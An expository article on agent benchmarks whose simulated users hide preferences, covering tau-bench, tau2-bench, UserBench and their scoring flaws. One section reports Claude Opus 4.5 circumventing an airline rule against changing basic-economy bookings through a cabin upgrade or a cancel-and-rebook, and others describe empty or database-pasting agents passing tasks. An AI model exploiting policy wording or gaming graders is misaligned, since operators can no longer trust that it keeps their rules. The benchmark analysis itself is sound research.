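# Hidden-preference user simulators in agent benchmarks and what they reveal

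## Hidden preferences and the difference between a correct and a preferred choice

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a person's behalf through tools, such as a flight search, a shop's catalogue or a booking system. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the result. In many benchmarks, the agent gets its full instructions at the start and then works alone. From 2024 onwards, several research groups built benchmarks in which a second language model plays the user and has preferences that are hidden from the agent at the start. The agent can learn these preferences only through conversation, and its score depends on whether its final choice fits them.

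Simulated users withhold some of their preferences, as real users often do. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Value of Information* that someone who asks for "a flight to London" has usually left out the budget, the departure time and the longest layover they would accept. The agent can guess these preferences or ask about them.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a travel-planning benchmark, includes the record of one such test. The agent, Qwen3-32B, had to arrange a hotel, a rental car and a restaurant in San Francisco for a user on a limited budget. It first asked about all three in general terms, and the simulated user replied that the question was too vague. The agent then listed specific points, including hotel parking, and the user remarked that it was reassuring to know the car was well taken care of. The agent read this as a wish for parking and found three hotels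 that offered it. The cheapest, Sunset Retreat, cost $1,280 for the week, and the next, Vista Point Lodge, cost $1,390. Over two further exchanges, the user spoke well of hotels rated around seven out of ten, which fitted both, and then of the flexibility of Vista Point's double room. The agent chose Vista Point, and the scoring program confirmed that it was the best hotel in the database. If the agent had taken the cheapest hotel with parking right after the search, its choice would have been consistent with everything the user had said so far but still wrong.

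### Three levels of success

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a direct flight from Boston to Chicago on Friday for under $300. Two $240 flights fit, one at 8 a.m. and one at 6 p.m. The traveller would prefer the early one, to have the afternoon in Chicago, but has not said so.

The agent has *completed* the task once it has booked anything, even a booking for Saturday. An *acceptable* option meets every hard requirement, which here means the route, the day, the direct flight and the price, so both Friday flights are acceptable. The *preferred* option ranks highest once all the traveller's preferences are considered, and here it is the 8 a.m. flight. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), another travel benchmark, distinguishes acceptable from preferred options in the same way, using hard constraints to determine which trips are feasible and soft preferences to rank them.

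Hidden wishes can be hard requirements as well as soft preferences. If the traveller has to be in Chicago by five o'clock but forgot to say so, the evening flight fails a hard requirement even though it matches the request. An agent that never asks may therefore choose an unacceptable option, or an acceptable one that the user doesn't prefer, and we can't tell which from a low score alone.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as "correct". *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, simulates customer service, and the user's instructions allow only one right final result, so the acceptable result is also the preferred one. In UserBench, a correct option satisfies all the user's preferences for that part of the trip, and the best option is the cheapest correct one. COMPASS scores acceptable and near-optimal recommendations separately. The claim that agents "choose correctly but not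 what the user prefers" therefore means something different in each benchmark, and has almost no meaning in τ-bench.

### The formal model

*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel, models the interaction as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the chooser sees only part of the true state. The user has a goal *g*, such as buying running shoes, and a finite set of preferences *P* = {*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ}, such as a price under $80 and the colour white. At each step the agent either acts in the environment, for example by running a search and getting results, or sends the user a message. The user's reply depends on *g*, *P*, the conversation so far and the agent's latest message.

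The agent never observes *P* directly, so its next step can depend only on the opening request, its own actions, and the results and replies it has received. Two users who have sent the same messages therefore look the same to the agent, even if their preferences differ. If one wants the morning flight and the other the evening flight, an agent that books immediately will treat them alike (apart from chance) and book the wrong flight for one of them. A more capable model may better estimate which preference is more common, but it cannot tell which of the two users it is serving.

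When the episode ends there is an outcome, written *ω*, or a null outcome if the agent has run out of time. A scoring function *r*(*ω*, *p*) gives each preference a value between 0 and 1 according to how well the outcome satisfies it. *ACCORD* derives several measures from this:

- Task completion is 1 if there is any outcome and 0 otherwise.
- The outcome score is the average of *r*(*ω*, *p*) over all the preferences in *P*, provided that the outcome meets the goal *g*. If it does not, the score is 0.
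- A perfect outcome requires an outcome score of exactly 1.

White running shoes at $95 would thus count as a completed task with an outcome score of 0.5, but as a failure on the strictest measure. Satisfying nine of a user's ten preferences also counts as a failure on that measure, so a very low perfect-outcome rate does not necessarily mean that agents missed most preferences.

The preferred option is the available outcome that maximises the user's utility *U*(*ω*; *P*), which measures how good the outcome is given the user's preferences. *ACCORD* in effect uses the average above, which weighs every preference equally but gives partial credit for an unmet soft preference. Qin and colleagues use either a single quantity, such as total price, or a count of the wishes that a trip fulfils. None of these formulas can represent a traveller who cares ten times as much about the departure time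 as about the wifi.

### When a question is worth asking

In the example of the two Friday flights, suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the traveller prefers the early one. The preferred flight has a utility of 1, and the other has a utility of 0.5 because it still gets the traveller to Chicago. Booking the early flight without asking yields 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average, while booking the late one yields 0.7. If the agent asks and gets a clear answer, it always books the preferred flight and obtains 1. Asking therefore adds 0.2, so the agent should ask if bothering the traveller reduces utility by less than that.

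Dong and colleagues give the general rule, which they take from work in decision theory by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). Let *b* be the agent's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible set of preferences *θ*. The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best available action *a*:

V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

Each possible answer *y* to a question *q* would shift the belief to a new one, b_y. The value of the question is the average value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

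VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the highest value net of its cost *c*, and acts when no question's value exceeds its cost.

In the flight example, the value of asking depends on how sure the agent is, how bad the wrong flight would be, and how clear the reply is. If the agent is already 95% sure of the early flight, the question is worth only 0.025. If the wrong flight is useless to the traveller (utility 0 instead of 0.5), the value of asking at 60% confidence doubles to 0.4. If the agent reads the reply correctly only 80% of the time, the average utility after asking is 0.9 and the question is worth 0.1. Unclear replies matter for UserBench, whose simulated users answer in hints. A question is worth nothing if its answer could not change the booking, even if it reveals a lot about the traveller.

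The rule is also usable in practice, at least on small problems. Dong and colleagues tested it in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, with language models estimating both the beliefs and the likely answers. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The drawbacks of asking a question are harder to measure. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that take the initiative, weighs interruption, misunderstanding and loss of privacy against the benefit of stepping in. Benchmarks mostly leave these drawbacks out. UserBench, in its basic setting, and *ACCORD* both end the conversation after 20 turns but deduct nothing for extra turns before then. Within that limit *c* is close to zero, so almost any relevant question is worth asking, and saving the user's time is a weak defence for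 an agent that asks little. But an agent tuned to score well on these tests might ask more than a real customer would tolerate.

### Origins

Preference elicitation, or getting people to reveal what they want, is older than language models. Researchers on task-oriented dialogue (such as booking a table or a train through conversation) and conversational recommendation treated it as a series of decisions, in which the system asks about an attribute of the items on offer, updates its estimate of what the person likes, and then recommends. *ACCORD* notes that this work kept elicitation separate from carrying out the task, whereas an agent has to do both at once. In the San Francisco episode, for example, the agent could ask a useful question about room types only because it had already searched.

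Language models made it possible for systems to ask people open questions on any subject. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) recruited 388 paid participants and compared ways of learning their preferences about which articles to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a form should accept. Some participants answered questions from GPT-4 for five minutes, and others wrote a short paragraph describing what they wanted. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements on new cases. Its yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the participants' paragraphs in all three settings, although the sample was too small to establish this for the moral questions. Participants generally found answering questions less demanding than writing.

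A more theoretical line of work began with *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a game where a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. Such games are also called assistance games (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, 2020), and the definition is still in use, for instance in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026).

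In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that knew nothing of her preferences beforehand would conclude from this that she favours paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but she does better overall because the robot learns from her choice that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

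Simulated users in benchmarks have no motive to help the agent learn their preferences. *ACCORD* instructs its simulated users to reveal a preference only under set conditions and not to volunteer several at once. The simulated user in *UserBench* volunteers a preference only after the agent has gone several turns without asking a useful question. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' terms, the user is part of the environment rather than a second player. These benchmarks therefore measure how well an agent draws preferences out of a fairly unhelpful user. Real customers who want a good flight may well be more helpful.

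### Why benchmark builders simulate the user

Cost is one reason, though the saving per conversation is small. Li and colleagues paid participants about $12 an hour, or about a dollar for five minutes, before recruitment costs. Yao and colleagues put the cost of the simulated user in τ-bench at $0.23 per retail task in 2024, on top of $0.38 for the agent. The saving adds up with repetition, since Yao and colleagues ran each of their 115 retail tasks more than 40 times while checking them, which makes at least 4,600 conversations.

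Those repeats would also be awkward with people because someone who has been through a scenario once knows what is coming the second time. A simulated user starts again from the same instructions and varies only in how it words its replies, so researchers can see whether an agent that succeeded once will succeed again.

The main appeal of these benchmarks is probably that each task has a known right answer. Yao and colleagues rewrote each user's instructions until only one final state of the shop's database was consistent with them, so a program can do the marking instead of human judges. Qin and colleagues list and score every feasible trip. For its shopping tasks, *ACCORD* starts from the answer by picking a product at random, then turns features and a budget that the product satisfies into the user's preferences.

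The drawback is that the designer determines the preferences. A simulated shopper whose wishes derive from an existing product mostly wants things that go together in the catalogue, whereas real shoppers also want combinations that the catalogue lacks. UserBench combines preferences drawn at random from a pool of 82, which gives variety but probably removes some of the regularities that a good travel agent relies on. For example, someone who flies business class is unlikely to want the cheapest motel. *ACCORD* calls its simulator a controllable proxy and warns that real users are noisier.

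Real people are also unreliable when they describe their own preferences. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one that ended in .edu. If a benchmark designer had copied the written rule into a simulated user's instructions, an agent that allowed the .edu address would have lost marks for a choice the participant was happy with. The same researchers also tried replacing their participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters, which worked well for articles and email addresses but not for the moral questions.

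## Tests that accept a single outcome

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024. Its tasks are set in a shop and an airline. The customer's hidden preferences affect the score only by determining the one outcome that earns credit.

### How a task runs

The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can read or change these records only through tools, such as one that cancels an order. It also receives a policy document describing what staff may do. The shop's policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. The tools enforce some rules, so they return an error if the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself. For example, the airline's free baggage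 allowance varies with cabin and membership tier, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

GPT-4 plays the customer, following a written instruction that gives an identity, a request and some preferences. The agent never sees this instruction, and the customer never sees the agent's tool calls. They exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation or the agent has used its 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls.

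A program then calculates the reward, *r*, from two checks:

r = r_action × r_output

The value of r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the annotated solution produces, and 0 otherwise. The value of r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the customer needed, each as an exact string, and 0 otherwise. Since the two are multiplied, failing either gives a reward of 0.

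### The Mei Davis task

Yao and colleagues illustrate the design with a customer, Mei Davis, who is in debt and says little. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one of the two. Her instruction specifies that, in this case, she prefers whichever saves her more money and wants to know both amounts. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the annotated solution is to return the bottle and mention both figures.

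The policy permits either action, and the agent cannot tell from Mei's request alone which she would choose. It has to tell her that she cannot have both and find out what matters to her. If her instruction had said that she cared most about replacing the chair, the exchange would have been the right answer, with the same request, policy and database.

| What the agent does | Database matches | Both amounts given | Reward |
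|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle and quotes both amounts | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but quotes only $54.04 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Exchanges the bed and chair and quotes both amounts | No | Yes | 0 |
| Quotes both amounts but changes nothing | No | Yes | 0 |
| Returns the bottle without her confirmation and quotes both amounts | Yes | Yes | 1 |

In the last row, the agent breaks the shop's policy, which requires the customer to confirm a return first. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 does not guarantee that the agent behaved properly throughout.

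### How the designers leave one right answer

To give each task a single right answer, the annotators drafted an instruction, ran the task with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcript and closed any gap they found. If the instruction didn't name a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose one card in one run and another in the next. The final database would then differ between runs even though the agent had made no mistake. After the repeated runs described earlier, the annotators rechecked every retail task with a success rate at or near zero. In a later sample of 115 retail conversations, 40 failed, and Yao and colleagues traced four of these failures to remaining typos or ambiguities in the instructions.

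When a test accepts only one outcome, a failure does not show what the agent got wrong. If an agent carries out Mei's exchange, it may have failed to ask what she cared about, or it may have learnt that she wanted the larger saving and then got the sums wrong. The reward is 0 in both cases, as it is for an action that the policy forbids. τ-bench scores therefore do not show how often agents choose an acceptable option that the customer does not prefer. UserBench ranks its correct options, so it can separate these cases to some extent.

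Yao and colleagues had to read the transcripts to find out why the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, failed. They attributed 36 of the 40 failures to the agent. In 55% of these, it entered a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it took the wrong kind of action, usually because it had misunderstood a rule, and in 19% it dealt with only part of the request.

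None of these categories separates missed preferences from other errors. For example, one simulated customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably powered by an AC adapter rather than a battery or USB. The agent failed to find the one lamp in the inventory that matched the request, and the customer approved the wrong lamp without checking its features. Yao and colleagues classed this as a wrong detail in a tool call. An agent that had never asked about the power source could have chosen the same wrong lamp and received the same classification.

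### Succeeding every time

A customer-service agent handles the same kind of request many times, so its average success rate leaves out something important, namely whether it succeeds consistently. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent has attempted a task *n* times and succeeded *c* times, the estimate is:

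pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* attempts, so the fraction is the share of those picks that contain only successes.

Suppose an agent attempts two tasks four times each, and succeeds all four times on the easier task and twice on the harder one. Its average success rate, pass^1, is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. There are six ways to pick two of a task's four attempts. Both attempts succeeded in all six pairs for the easier task, but in only one pair for the harder task, so pass^2 is (1 + 1/6) / 2, or about 0.58. Pass^3 is 0.5, because the agent never succeeded three times on the harder task.

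Researchers normally test code generation with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. In the same example, pass@2 is about 0.92. Pass@k makes sense when a programmer can run several candidate programs and keep one that works, but a customer usually has only one conversation.

Repeating a task also exposes some kinds of guessing. An agent that picked at random between Mei's two options, and always quoted both amounts, would pass half the time but have only a 1 in 256 chance of passing eight times in a row. But an agent that always favoured returns over exchanges would pass her task every time without learning anything about her. A high pass^k shows consistency, which may come from a default that happens to suit the customer.

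At launch, the best agent, based on GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks. Claude 3 Opus reached 44.2% and 34.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 20.0% and 10.8%. GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail, the chance of solving a task in all eight trials, was just under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so its successes were concentrated in tasks it solved nearly every time.

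When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell by 4.4 percentage points on the retail tasks and 22.4 points on the airline tasks. Most of the retail tasks it could solve required only common sense and the customer's details, while the airline tasks depended heavily on the airline's own rules.

### Faults in the tasks and the scoring

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten agent benchmarks against a list of design faults. An agent that returned only empty responses succeeded on 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than GPT-4o did. In 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right result is an unchanged database. An agent can reach that result by recognising the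 rule and refusing, or by doing nothing. pass^k does not solve the problem, because an agent that never acts gets the same result on every trial and would also score 38% on pass^8.

More than a third of the airline score therefore requires no knowledge of the customer's preferences. Zhu and colleagues say the fault overestimates performance by 38%, but this figure is better read as an upper limit. An agent that looks up the ticket, applies the rule and explains the refusal deserves its mark, and the scores do not show how many agents did so.

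They also found that 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks require only that certain text from the database appear in the agent's messages. An agent that pasted the entire database into the conversation would pass these.

The audit by Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench credit for a unique correct database state and for verified answers, though for the answers it relied on Yao and colleagues' own account of how they had checked them. But Princeton University's HAL leaderboard later reported known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and its cleaned version of the test keeps only the other 26. Some of the answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required cancellations that the policy forbids, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed those tasks.

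Such errors also occur outside customer service. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found that the program behind one set of tax questions ignored a rule in the questions' instructions. Applying the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers and narrowed the gap between the models they compared.

### A second version, with a customer who can act

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the shop and the airline and added a telecom company whose simulated customers have their own tools. A customer can, for example, check the status bar of a simulated phone or switch off airplane mode, but only the agent can change the customer's account. The agent has to work out what is wrong by asking the customer to check and try things.

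The customer obviously wants a working connection, so the hidden information here is mainly the state of the phone. The scoring program checks conditions such as whether the phone has service, instead of comparing the whole database with an annotated copy, so in principle more than one final state can pass.

GPT-4.1 succeeded in 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. When Barres and colleagues gave it direct control of the phone and a written summary of the problem, its telecom success rate rose 18 points. Some of its failures therefore came from having to work through the user, even though the user had no preferences to discover.

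Barres and colleagues also had annotators read 200 transcripts and mark the simulated customer's mistakes. They found mistakes in 40% of retail conversations, 47% of airline conversations and 16% of telecom conversations. Most were harmless, but they made the task impossible, even for a perfect agent, in 12% of retail, 13% of airline and 6% of telecom conversations. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom error rate to the phone's tools, which limit what the customer can do or report. The telecom tasks themselves also seem sound. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports no major faults in the 114 tasks and minor faults in five.

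### Claude Opus 4.5 and the basic economy ticket

An answer key can also fail when an agent finds a solution the annotators did not foresee. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 described such a case in the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy bookings. Some simulated customers ask for a change anyway, including one who has had a death in the family, and the answer key lists refusal as the correct outcome.

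Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways around the rule. One was to cancel the booking and make a new one. The other used a clause that lets all passengers, including those in basic economy, change cabin. The model upgraded the customer to a cabin whose bookings can be changed, then moved the flights. The agent received a reward of 0, although the customer got the new dates.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the upgrade route legitimate and presents it as creative problem-solving, but concedes that similar behaviour elsewhere might count as reward hacking (exploiting the wording of a goal in a way its author did not intend). The system card is more cautious, describing a gap between the letter and the spirit of the policy. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out any route to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes.

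Anthropic has an interest in seeing its model's failures as successes, but the airline's wording does seem to allow the upgrade route. Cancelling and rebooking is harder to judge. Yao and colleagues used it in 2024 as an example of what a good agent should propose to a customer with a basic economy ticket. Whether it is right presumably depends on the airline's conditions for cancelling, and a short description of the case is not enough to tell.

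If the customer was willing to pay for the upgrade, the policy as written allowed the outcome they preferred, but the answer key excluded it. In that case, the outcome marked correct was not the one the customer preferred, although the two were meant to match. This mismatch probably arose from how the tasks were refined. Trial runs with GPT-4 Turbo could reveal only the ambiguities that this model ran into, and Yao and colleagues warned that relying on it introduced a bias. A stronger agent that reads the policy more closely may find permitted outcomes that nobody had thought to exclude.

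Anthropic corrected these and other faults in the airline tasks and tested three of its models on both versions:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 perform equally well on the original tasks but score ten points apart on the corrected ones. Sonnet 4.5's seven-point lead over Opus 4.1 also disappears after the corrections. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models. It wrote the corrections itself, so some caution is warranted, but Sierra has since added several of them to its own version of the benchmark.

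### Scores in 2026

Agents now score far higher on the retail tasks than they did when the benchmark launched. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first in August 2026, with 91.9%, on AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, a list of published scores. The list is labeled τ-bench, but its score for Claude Opus 4.5, 88.9%, matches Anthropic's result on τ²-bench, so the scores probably come from the newer version. On the airline tasks, Claude Fable 5 led with 79.9% in October 2026, according to a copy of OpenRouter's results page. OpenRouter, which routes requests to companies that host models, runs these tasks continuously to compare the hosts rather than the models. On the telecom tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.2% in November 2025.

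These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because the simulated customer and the tasks have both changed. GPT-4 played the customer at launch, and GPT-4.1 played it in the tests by Barres and colleagues. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1 and gave its agents extra instructions aimed at their known mistakes. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods, used Claude Opus 4.6 as the customer and a release of τ²-bench with more than 75 fixes to the retail and airline tasks. Leaked test tasks are another concern. In December 2025, Princeton removed one type of agent from its airline leaderboard because the examples given to that agent included test tasks.

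Even so, the retail scores are evidence against the general claim that agents rarely choose what the user prefers. Where the correct and preferred outcomes coincide, an agent that succeeds in about 90% of tasks reaches the preferred outcome just as often. This assumes that the annotated outcome is what a real customer would want, but human participants have sometimes disagreed with τ-bench's reward.

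Sierra's latest version, τ³-Bench, is harder, mainly for reasons that have little to do with preferences. Its new banking tasks require the agent to find the relevant rules in 698 company documents, and success still depends on making the right changes to a database. GPT-5.2, the best model Sierra tested, completed about 25% of these tasks. When Sierra gave agents the exact documents they needed, the success rate rose only to 40%, so most failures came after the search, when the agent had to interpret the rules and carry out the steps.

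## Tests that rank the correct options

UserBench, which Salesforce and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released in July 2025, has agents choose from lists of options, such as flights and hotels, that the designers graded in advance. τ-bench tasks, by contrast, have a single right outcome. Qian and colleagues summarise their results as a disconnect between completing tasks and serving the user. They report that, on average, the agents' answers matched everything the user wanted only 20% of the time, as the benchmark defines a match.

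### Trips and options

Each task is a trip with two to four parts. A part is a flight, hotel, apartment, rental car or restaurant, and the user has two to four preferences about each one. The easiest trips involve four preferences in total and the hardest twelve. Qian and colleagues prepared 902 hints for the 82 preferences in their pool, or about eleven per preference. Each hint must imply its preference unambiguously without stating it.

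One of their examples is a user who wants a direct flight. Instead of saying so, the user mentions keeping a tight schedule and preferring routes that "minimize transit time". Strictly speaking, this would also fit someone who is happy with a short layover, so the hints may not all be as unambiguous as intended. Among the three flights from New York to San Francisco that Qian and colleagues print as samples, both readings favour the same one, F14:

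| Option | Route | Hours | Fare | Business-class upgrade | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F14 | Direct | 6 | $350 | $150 | Correct |
| F2 | Via Los Angeles | 8, including a 2-hour layover | $400 | $250 | Wrong |
| F10 | Direct, on "Fantasy Air" | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | Noise |

The agent sees the routes, times and prices but not the grades. Noise options like F10 are either impossible or irrelevant to the search, such as a flight in the opposite direction. F2 is a usable flight to the right city, and it would be acceptable to someone who had asked only for a flight to San Francisco. It is wrong here because this traveller dislikes layovers. UserBench treats every hidden preference as a hard requirement, so an option that misses one preference scores no higher than one that misses them all.

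Each list contains ten wrong options and five noise options, which GPT-4o wrote under human supervision. It probably also contains three correct options, including the best one. The appendix describes one best option and two other correct ones, and the discussion of the results also mentions three correct options. The table of statistics lists one best and three correct, which could mean three in all or three besides the best.

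### How the simulated user responds

On each of its 20 turns, the agent can search the database, send the user a message or submit an answer. A search must cover one part of the trip and include every necessary detail, such as a flight's origin, destination and date. If it does, the agent receives the whole list of options for that part, including the wrong and noise options. Every fifth search fails with a system error to imitate unreliable tools.

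The agent cannot use searches to narrow the list, so once it has learnt a preference, it has to compare the options itself. In one published episode, DeepSeek-V3 searched for apartments in Austin, then searched again for apartments with two or three bedrooms, and the program referred it back to the first results.

GPT-4o plays the user. It first sorts each message from the agent into one of four types, and the type determines the reply:

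| The agent's message | The user's reply |
|---|---|
| A concrete question that matches one of the user's preferences | A hint at that preference |
| A concrete question that matches none of them | A fixed reply that the user has no particular preference on this point, or may already have mentioned it |
| A general question, such as whether the user has any preferences for the car | A fixed reply that the question is too vague |
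| Anything else | A short, neutral remark that reveals nothing |

If the agent goes three turns without asking a question of the first type, the user volunteers a hint about a randomly chosen remaining preference. Qian and colleagues count this as passive elicitation and a hint given in answer to a question as active elicitation.

A message reveals at most one preference, even if it touches on several. On the hardest trips, which have three parts and four preferences about each, an agent would need three searches, twelve questions that each reveal a preference, and three answers. That takes 18 of its 20 turns, so it can learn every preference only if it makes no more than two mistakes in guessing which subjects the user cares about.

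Agents also have to guess how GPT-4o will classify their questions. In another published episode, Claude 4 Sonnet was arranging a flight from Los Angeles to New York. It first asked about connections, airlines, amenities and luggage in one message, and the user replied with a hint about connecting flights. It then asked about airlines, luggage and amenities together, and the user called the questions too vague. The user had no preference when asked about luggage alone, but spoke warmly of United when asked about airlines alone. Both earlier messages had included the airline question, and a human traveller would probably have answered it the first time. UserBench therefore partly measures how quickly an agent learns to ask this particular user one thing at a time.

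Claude then asked about layovers and chose the best flight after hearing three of the user's four flight preferences. Qwen3-32B had also heard three of four preferences when it found the best hotel in San Francisco. An agent can therefore succeed without learning every preference, if the ones it has heard rule out enough of the wrong options.

### What the score rewards

For each part of the trip, the agent earns 1.0 for the best option, 0.8 for any other correct option and 0 for everything else. The trip's score is the average over its parts. If an agent picks the best flight, a correct hotel that is not the best, and a rental car that violates one preference, it scores (1.0 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 = 0.6.

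"Best" here means the cheapest of the correct options, counting any extras the user needs. A user who wants business class would pay $500 for F14, a $350 fare plus a $150 upgrade. Another direct flight with a $320 fare and a $220 upgrade would cost $540, so F14 would be the better choice despite its higher fare.

The user ends every opening request by saying that their budget is limited and that they would like the cheapest option that satisfies their preferences. The agent therefore knows from the start how the user would rank the correct options, and only has to discover which options are correct. If it picks a correct option that is not the best, it most likely made a mistake comparing prices. The hidden preferences can still matter a little, because an agent that has not learned that the user prefers business class will leave the cost of the upgrade out of its calculations.

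UserBench's evidence that agents miss hidden preferences is therefore how rarely they choose a correct option at all. It does not test whether agents find an acceptable option but overlook the one the user secretly prefers. Accordingly, 0.8 of each point depends on satisfying the preferences and only the remaining 0.2 on price.

### Results with one choice for each part

In the main version of the test, the agent may submit only one option for each part of the trip. Qian and colleagues tested eleven models, all from mid-2025 or earlier. These are the results for the three strongest and two of the weaker ones:

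| Agent | Best option | Correct option (including best) | Score | Valid searches | Preferences elicited actively | Preferences elicited passively |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 36.1% | 0.329 | 82.5% | 24.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.5% | 32.8% | 0.317 | 77.4% | 23.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26.0% | 31.8% | 0.307 | 74.3% | 26.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4% | 21.1% | 0.206 | 79.4% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
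| GPT-4o mini | 10.2% | 17.3% | 0.166 | 76.1% | 12.9% | 12.5% |

Averaged over all eleven models, agents chose a correct option for 22% of the parts and the best option for 15%. The 20% in the summary by Qian and colleagues is evidently the 22% rounded down. Because that figure counts single parts, the share of trips in which an agent got every part right must be lower.

About two-thirds of GPT-4o's choices were not correct by UserBench's definition, and when the leading agents did find a correct option, it was the best one more than half the time. These figures do not fit the claim that agents choose correctly but miss what the user prefers. The claim fits better if "correctly" means only that the agent carried out the visible steps of the task, such as searching properly and submitting an answer.

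The DeepSeek-V3 episode is an example. The user wanted an apartment and a rental car in Austin. The agent asked one question, about the number of travellers, and the user was not sure. The agent then recommended an apartment and a car, neither of which suited the user's preferences. By the standard of task completion it succeeded, because it recommended one of each, but it had learnt nothing about the user.

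Three of the 13 options that aren't noise are correct, so an agent that asked no questions, discarded the five noise options and picked at random from the rest would be correct 23% of the time. GPT-4o did clearly better. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o mini did slightly worse, but agents also lose marks for any part they don't answer, so these two models' choices may have been somewhat better than random.

Qian and colleagues conclude that understanding users is harder for agents than using tools. They note that about 80% of the best agents' searches were valid, compared with fewer than 30% of their messages to the user. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because a search is valid if it repeats details the agent already has, while a message is valid only if it happens to touch on something the user cares about. Claude's question about luggage was sensible to ask a business traveller, but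 it counted as invalid because this user had no view on luggage.

The share of preferences elicited is stronger evidence. Claude 4 Sonnet received the largest share of any agent, 34% including those the user volunteered, so it usually chose with about two-thirds of the user's preferences still undisclosed. GPT-4o received fewer but scored slightly higher, so agents also differ in how well they use the preferences they receive.

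The paper's text gives the number of test tasks as 417, but its table of statistics lists 118 easy, 201 medium and 152 hard tasks, which add up to 471. The later version of the benchmark also has 471, so 417 is probably a typo with two digits swapped.

The second concerns Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.125 but chose a correct option for only 8% of the parts. Since no choice earns more than 1, the score should not exceed 0.08 if both figures are averages over the same parts. Averaging over trips could raise the score to about 0.10 at most, because trips with few parts would then count for more. The rest of the gap is unexplained. For GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, the scores agree closely with the other columns.

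### Results with several choices

In a second version, the agent may submit several options for each part, one at a time, and only the most successful one counts. If it submits a correct hotel and then the best hotel, for example, it earns 1.0 for that part. Wrong answers cost nothing except the turn. Most scores rose considerably:

| Agent | Score, one choice | Score, several choices | Preferences elicited, one choice | Preferences elicited, several choices |
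|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 0.710 | 27.3% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 0.673 | 29.7% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.307 | 0.612 | 34.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.206 | 0.411 | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.166 | 0.283 | 25.4% | 20.2% |

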